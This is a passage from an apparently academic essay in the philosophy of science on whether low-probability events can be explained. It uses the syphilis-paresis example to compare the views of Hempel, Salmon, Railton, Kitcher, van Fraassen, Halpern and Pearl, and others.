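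Both philosophers had a good reason to accept this. If a class is homogeneous, nothing knowable beforehand separates the members with the outcome from those without it. Anyone who insists on a different explanation for each group is asking for a fact that doesn't exist. Salmon wrote that improbable events simply happen with a certain definite frequency, and that "no further explanation can be required or can be given". It would also be strange if someone who fully understood how a coin behaves could explain its common results but not its rare ones, when the same process produces both.

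Salmon need not say that the 950 stayed well *because* they had syphilis, since the full explanation shows that the infection lowered their chance of staying well. But on his account, a fact can help explain an outcome whether it made that outcome more or less likely. The infection therefore counts as explanatory in both cases, although it caused the illness of the fifty and did nothing to keep the 950 healthy. This is harmless if explaining an outcome means collecting everything relevant to it, but Mellor's complaint stands if it means saying what produced the outcome.

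### Do larger probabilities explain better?

In most of the later debate, philosophers have assumed that improbable events can be explained, and have asked whether probable ones are explained *better*. Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argued that they are, and named this view "size elitism". He granted that the paresis case shows that an explanation does not need a high probability. "Egalitarians", such as Railton, think the size of the probability makes no difference. An elitist has to say that syphilis would explain each case of paresis better if a quarter of untreated syphilitics developed the disease, as Salmon believed, than if only two or three in a hundred did.

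Strevens's main evidence came from the history of physics. In the nineteenth century, the theory that heat is the motion of molecules competed with the theory that it is a fluid called caloric. According to Strevens, the molecular theory overtook its rival in explanatory power once statistical mechanics showed that moving molecules were *highly likely* to produce the observed behaviour of gases. He argued that if egalitarians were right, showing that molecules might produce this behaviour would have been enough, and the advance would make no sense.

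Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, replied that this misdescribes the egalitarian. On Railton's view, a complete explanation states all the lawful connections behind an event, including its exact chance. "It was possible" leaves out most of that information, so an egalitarian can also say that statistical mechanics improved the explanation. This answers Strevens's argument as he put it, but it does not settle what physicists would have thought of a theory that gave an exact but tiny chance.

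Elliott's answer to another elitist, Bradford Skow, helps with that question. Skow imagined an atom that decays quickly and two theories, one that made this likely and one that made it unlikely. He argued that we should believe the first theory because it explains the decay better. Elliott agreed that we should believe the first theory, but for a different reason. Suppose the theories seemed equally plausible beforehand, and gave the decay chances of 90% and 10%. By the ordinary rules of probability, the decay makes the first theory nine times as likely to be true as the second, and we can work this out without comparing explanations. If the second theory were true after all, an egalitarian could still say that it explained the decay as well as the first would have if that one were true.

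She supported the distinction with an everyday example. All the boxers at her dog park have short tails. Perhaps owners cropped all the tails, or perhaps they cropped some and the other dogs were born with short tails. The first hypothesis is simpler because it involves only one cause, so it is the better one to believe, but in her view either hypothesis, if true, would give an equally deep understanding of the short tails. Elliott's replies remove two arguments for elitism but don't show that it is false. Someone can still find a 90% chance more satisfying than a 10% one, even when both are known to be correct.

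Clatterbuck (2020), in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations*, questioned Strevens's choice of physics and argued that biology provides better test cases. She argued that biologists favoured theories for giving outcomes the *correct* probabilities, which were not always high. In Mendelian inheritance, for example, when both parents carry one copy of a recessive gene, each child has a probability of 1/4 of showing the trait. A theory that raised the figure to 3/4 would be worse because it would be wrong. Strevens could reply that he was comparing true explanations of different events and never meant to recommend false ones. But his historical argument was about why scientists preferred one theory to another, and if they wanted correct probabilities, their preference is no evidence that high probabilities explain better.

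Hicks and Wilson (2021), in *How chance explains*, argued that the setup of a chance process explains its outcome. On their view, the probability is not part of that explanation, but explains why the setup explains the outcome. In the paresis case, the infection explains the illness, and the rate of two or three in a hundred belongs to an account of how the infection explains it. This is close to Scriven's view of laws, and they count him as a forerunner. Unlike him, they call any explanation by chance irreducibly partial, since the setup never guarantees the outcome.

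On their view, even a very unlikely outcome has an explanation of this kind. They admitted that this sounds implausible, and tried to soften it by saying that a low chance can explain why an outcome occurred but not why it occurred *rather than* a likelier one. This distinction works well for a die, since the throw can explain why a five came up without explaining why it wasn't some other number. It works less well for paresis, where there are only two outcomes and the likelier one is not getting the disease. It is hard to see how the infection could explain why the patient got paresis without also explaining why he got it rather than staying well.

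## Missing factors, causes and contrasts

When a doctor says that a patient has paresis because of untreated syphilis, most people will suspect that there is more to find out. Presumably something about this patient, or the strain he caught, made him develop paresis when most people with untreated syphilis do not. In 1971 Salmon called the class of untreated syphilitics homogeneous only as far as anyone knew. He granted that experience with other diseases may justify the suspicion, and that we may be convinced that the class is not really homogeneous.

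Paresis was more common among the men in the Oslo records than among the women, so people could already divide untreated syphilitics by sex. Unless chance produced the difference, sex is a relevant factor, though a weak one that leaves paresis improbable for both men and women.

### A factor that splits the class

Of the 100,000 people in the invented population, 1,000 have untreated latent syphilis, and 50 of those 1,000 develop paresis. Suppose researchers discover a much stronger factor, Q, which 60 of the 1,000 have.

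| Group | People | Cases of paresis | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated latent syphilis, with Q | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| Untreated latent syphilis, without Q | 940 | 5 | about 0.005 |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 0 | 0 |

For 45 of the 50 patients, the discovery helps Hempel's account. It raises the probability of their illness from 0.05 to 0.75, which is still not close to 1 but makes paresis more likely than not. For the other five, it lowers the probability from 0.05 to about 0.005. If an explanation must make the illness probable, doctors are now further from explaining these five cases than before they knew about Q, which is odd because they have learned more about the disease. On Salmon's account, the discovery improves the explanation in all 50 cases.

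Hempel could answer that the search should continue until somebody finds what made the five susceptible. The search might succeed, but if there is nothing to find, he has to say that their illness has no explanation, even though it came from the same infection as everyone else's.

Researchers have found some candidates for factors like Q, although they mostly study neurosyphilis, which is syphilis of the nervous system in any form, including paresis. The review *Treponema pallidum’s neural invasion* links a higher risk to variants in three genes for toll-like receptors, proteins that recognise microbes, and in the gene for interleukin-10, which dampens inflammation. The strain of the bacteria seems to matter too, since some strains invaded the nervous system more severely than others in infected rabbits. *Global research trends in neurosyphilis* names HIV infection as the most important risk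 factor, though HIV cannot have affected the Oslo patients.

Nothing in this research separates patients as sharply as Q would. *Factors associated with cerebrospinal fluid abnormalities suggestive of neurosyphilis in HIV-negative patients* reports that, among 805 patients with secondary syphilis, those over 39 had about 2.7 times the odds of such abnormalities. If age had the same effect on paresis, it would raise a 3% risk to about 8%. *Symptomatic neurosyphilis in HIV-negative patients* still describes the bacteria's pattern of invasion as unpredictable. A doctor today could therefore add several factors to Scriven's explanation, but probably not enough to make the patient's paresis likely.

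### When there is nothing more to find

Salmon's example from physics rules out a missing factor. A piece of metal is an alloy of radioactive uranium-238 and stable lead-206, and during a particular minute one of its atoms decays. We might explain the decay by saying that the atom was uranium. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, so each atom has a chance of only about 3 in 10 million billion of decaying in a given minute, while a lead atom has no chance. Like having syphilis in the paresis example, being uranium is necessary for the outcome but leaves it very improbable.

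According to the best current physical theory, no difference between uranium atoms determines which will decay first. So if "it was uranium" explains an atom's decay, it does so without being short for a longer explanation that would make the decay probable. Salmon concluded that the explanation of paresis can have some value even without the factors that doctors hope to add later.

One could try to restore a high probability by considering many cases together. Among 100 untreated men, at the Oslo rate of about 3%, the probability that at least one will develop paresis is about 95%. Salmon replied that this sort of calculation explains why improbable events sometimes happen, but not why a particular one happened.

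The uranium example will not persuade someone who thinks that the decay has no explanation. The philosopher John Watkins took that view, as Salmon reports. He held that physics can explain why an atom had a certain chance of decaying, but that if chance decided the matter, the decay itself "simply defies explanation". Railton disagreed, and proposed a model for explaining chance events in three steps:

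1. Derive from quantum theory a law that gives every uranium-238 nucleus a certain small probability of decaying within a given interval.
2. Deduce that this nucleus had that probability.
3. Add that it did decay.

The third step is a remark rather than a premise, because an argument that assumed the decay in order to prove it would be circular. Railton's model shows where the small possibility of decay came from, and that this possibility was realized by chance. He admitted that it does not show that the decay had to happen, or that anyone should have expected it. He thought that anyone who asks for more is asking for chance events to be explained as if chance were not involved.

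In Railton's model, the law in the first step must include every relevant factor, or it is false. "Untreated syphilitics have a 3% chance of paresis" leaves out at least sex and probably genes and strains, so the doctors do not have a full explanation. But Railton distinguished the complete account of an event, which he called the ideal explanatory text, from information about parts of it. He thought people routinely explain things successfully by supplying such information. A doctor who cites the infection supplies a large part of the account of the patient's paresis. Railton can therefore agree with Hempel that the explanation is incomplete and still count it as an explanation.

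### Relevant factors and causes

The falling barometer is a problem for the idea that syphilis explains paresis simply because it is statistically relevant. Storms are much more common on days when the barometer has dropped, so the drop is statistically relevant to storms much as syphilis is to paresis, yet it predicts storms without explaining them.

Salmon first tried to solve this problem using only probabilities. He said that a widespread drop in air pressure *screens off* the barometer reading from the storm, because the reading makes no further difference once we know about the pressure. In general, *D* screens off *C* from *B* within a class *A* if

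$$
P(B \mid A \,\&\, C \,\&\, D) = P(B \mid A \,\&\, D) \neq P(B \mid A \,\&\, C).
$$

Suppose storms occur on 80% of the days when the pressure drops, whatever the barometer reads, but on only 70% of the days when the barometer drops, because it is sometimes faulty. Then the pressure screens off the reading, but not vice versa. Under Salmon's rule, a factor loses its explanatory value when another factor screens it off.

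This rule removes the barometer, but it also removes some genuine causes. Salmon himself noted that latent syphilis screens off primary and secondary syphilis. Once we know that someone has the latent infection, learning that he had the primary stage does not change the probability of paresis. Yet the primary infection led to the latent one and so, eventually, to his brain damage. The probabilities can follow the same pattern whether *C* is a side effect of *D*, like the barometer reading, or an earlier cause that works through *D*, like the primary infection, so we have to know what causes what to tell the two apart.

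Salmon came to accept that probabilities were not enough to explain an event. His *Why Ask, "Why?"?* (1978) discusses soldiers who watched an American atomic test at close range in 1957. Eight of the 2,235 developed leukaemia, a rate far below 1% but higher than normally expected. Salmon still held that the exposure could explain a soldier's leukaemia despite the low probability, but he also wanted to know why exposure and leukaemia go together. The bomb emits radiation, which reaches the soldier and alters cells in a way that leaves them susceptible to the disease. Without such a causal account, he wrote, a list of relevant factors was hardly an explanation. By 1984, he valued statistical relevance only as evidence of causes.

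Paresis fits this later view well because the bacteria survive in the body for years and then damage the brain. This causal process also distinguishes syphilis from Hempel's sweepstakes ticket, which the probabilities alone could not do.

Thinking about causes also helps with the syphilitics who stay well. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys proposed that explanations of chance events should say that something happened *because of* some causes and *despite* others. One of the five patients without Q has paresis because of his infection and despite lacking Q. A syphilitic who never develops paresis stays well despite his infection. Humphreys required at least one cause that favoured the outcome, so the infection alone cannot explain why anyone stayed healthy. Salmon had been willing to let the same facts explain both an outcome and its absence, and Humphreys's requirement meets Mellor's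 objection to doing so.

Hempel could still grant that syphilis caused the paresis but deny that it explains the paresis. Salmon argued against this separation of causes from explanations with two imaginary sweet machines borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. The first machine never gives out a chocolate bar without a coin, but sometimes, by chance, it takes the coin and gives nothing. The second always gives a bar for a coin, but sometimes, by chance, it gives one for free. Mackie thought the coin causes the bar to come out of the first machine but not the second, where the bar might have come out anyway. Yet anyone who thinks all explanations are deductive must say that the coin explains the bar only in the second.

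Mackie's judgement about the second machine is debatable. If the coin set off the mechanism this time, it seems to have caused the bar to come out, even if one might have come out without a coin. The first machine is the better comparison with paresis. If it gave a chocolate bar for only 3 coins in 100, then under Hempel's 1965 standard, we could not explain why a bar came out by citing the coin just inserted.

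### A causal model of paresis

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, defined explanation mathematically in terms of causes and applied the definition to Scriven's example. Their model has a variable *S* for syphilis and a variable *P* for paresis, each equal to 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Background factors *U*₁ determine whether he has syphilis. An unobserved disposition *U*₂ determines whether syphilis will lead to paresis. In its simplest form, the model comes to two equations:

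$$
S = U_1, \qquad P = S \times U_2.
$$

If the patient has paresis, both *S* and *U*₂ must be 1. To test whether syphilis is a cause, one sets *S* to 0 and leaves everything else alone. *P* then becomes 0, so syphilis is a cause. The barometer fails the same test, because forcing the needle up would not stop the rain.

On their definition, an explanation is roughly a fact that the person asking doesn't yet know, and that would be a cause of the explanandum in every situation that person considers possible in which the fact is true. What explains the paresis therefore depends on who is asking. A specialist who knows the model can infer from the patient's paresis that he had both syphilis and the disposition, so she needs no explanation. For someone who doesn't know the model, the explanation is how the disease works together with the fact that the patient had syphilis.

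The low frequency of paresis does not matter to Halpern and Pearl's definition, because anyone who asks why the patient has paresis already knows that he has it. In every situation consistent with both the model and the illness, he has the disposition, and syphilis is a cause. Hempel similarly suggested that we tacitly add "and he was susceptible", but Halpern and Pearl leave the susceptibility in the background.

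They also measure how powerful an explanation is. For a complete explanation, this is the probability it gave the outcome before anyone observed the outcome. At the Oslo rates, syphilis scores only .02 or .03 as an explanation of paresis. In their theory, Hempel's complaint is therefore a reason to call the explanation weak, but not to reject it.

The model assumes that a hidden disposition determines the outcome in every case. Halpern and Pearl remark that people often create explanations by naming something unknown, as when they introduce gods or name a cluster of symptoms. "Disposition to paresis" may likewise be only a name until somebody finds out what the disposition is. For a uranium atom, *U*₂ might stand only for the fact that the atom decayed.

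### Why the mayor?

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who developed a theory of why-questions around 1980, thought that an explanation also depends on which alternatives the questioner has in mind. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton told him why he robbed banks rather than other places. Van Fraassen called the set of alternatives, together with what actually happened, the contrast class.

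In van Fraassen's version of Scriven's example, the patient is the mayor of a town. His syphilis is a good answer to the question of why he has paresis rather than the other townspeople, who never had syphilis. It doesn't answer the question of why he has paresis rather than other people with untreated syphilis, because they have the infection too. Factor Q would help with the second question if the mayor had it. If he were one of the five patients without Q, lacking it would make it more puzzling that he fell ill when 15 people with Q did not.

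In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, Kitcher used the same two questions to defend the view that all explanation is deductive, an even stricter standard than Hempel's. He suggested that every syphilitic with some further property X may develop paresis. If so, the infection is part of a complete deductive explanation, and doctors need to find X before they can explain why the mayor fell ill rather than other syphilitics. If no such property exists, nobody can explain this, just as nobody can explain why one electron passes through a barrier that reflects nine out of ten. Kitcher thought that physicists cannot explain why a particular electron bounced back either, although that was 90% probable. For him, a high probability is useful only as a sign that a deductive explanation might be found.

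Kitcher found a question that, even if the missing factor X does not exist, we can answer deductively by citing the infection: given that one of the townspeople developed paresis, why was it the mayor? Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and the mayor was the only person in town with untreated syphilis, so it must have been him.

The deduction is valid, but it depends on the mayor being the only syphilitic in town. If the town clerk had untreated syphilis too, it would follow only that either the mayor or the clerk developed paresis. Yet learning about the clerk does not seem to make the doctors' explanation of the mayor's illness any worse. Kitcher's question also presupposes that somebody in the town fell ill, and the mayor's family may want that explained too.

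In a case much like that of the soldiers, a man's exposure to atomic testing raises his chance of a certain cancer from .0001 to .02, and he dies of it. Salmon held that the government partly caused his death. Kitcher held that the government caused him to be at greater risk, and that he then had bad luck. By the same reasoning, syphilis would explain why the mayor was at risk of paresis but not why he has it. This further consequence of Kitcher's view is hard to accept, because the bacteria themselves did the damage.

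Contrasts settle part of the dispute between Hempel and Scriven. Scriven can say that the infection explains why the mayor has paresis and his uninfected neighbours don't, and Hempel can say that it doesn't explain why the mayor has paresis and most other syphilitics don't. But listing the alternatives doesn't determine what counts as a good answer. Salmon and Kitcher pointed out that van Fraassen put no limits on the kind of relevance an answer needs, so an astrologer could use his theory to explain the date of President Kennedy's death by the positions of the planets when Kennedy was born. Ruling that out requires something like the causes that Salmon had turned to.

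The two sides also still disagree about a third contrast, between the mayor's having paresis and his staying well. In the invented population, the infection shortens the odds against paresis from 1,999:1 to 19:1. Van Fraassen asked only that an answer favour what happened over the alternatives by improving its odds, which the infection does. Hempel, in 1965, wanted the answer to make the illness the more likely result. Scriven's case rests on the fact that the mayor would certainly not have developed paresis without the infection, and Hempel's on the fact that he probably would not have developed it even with the infection. Both facts remain true whichever contrast the questioner has in mind.
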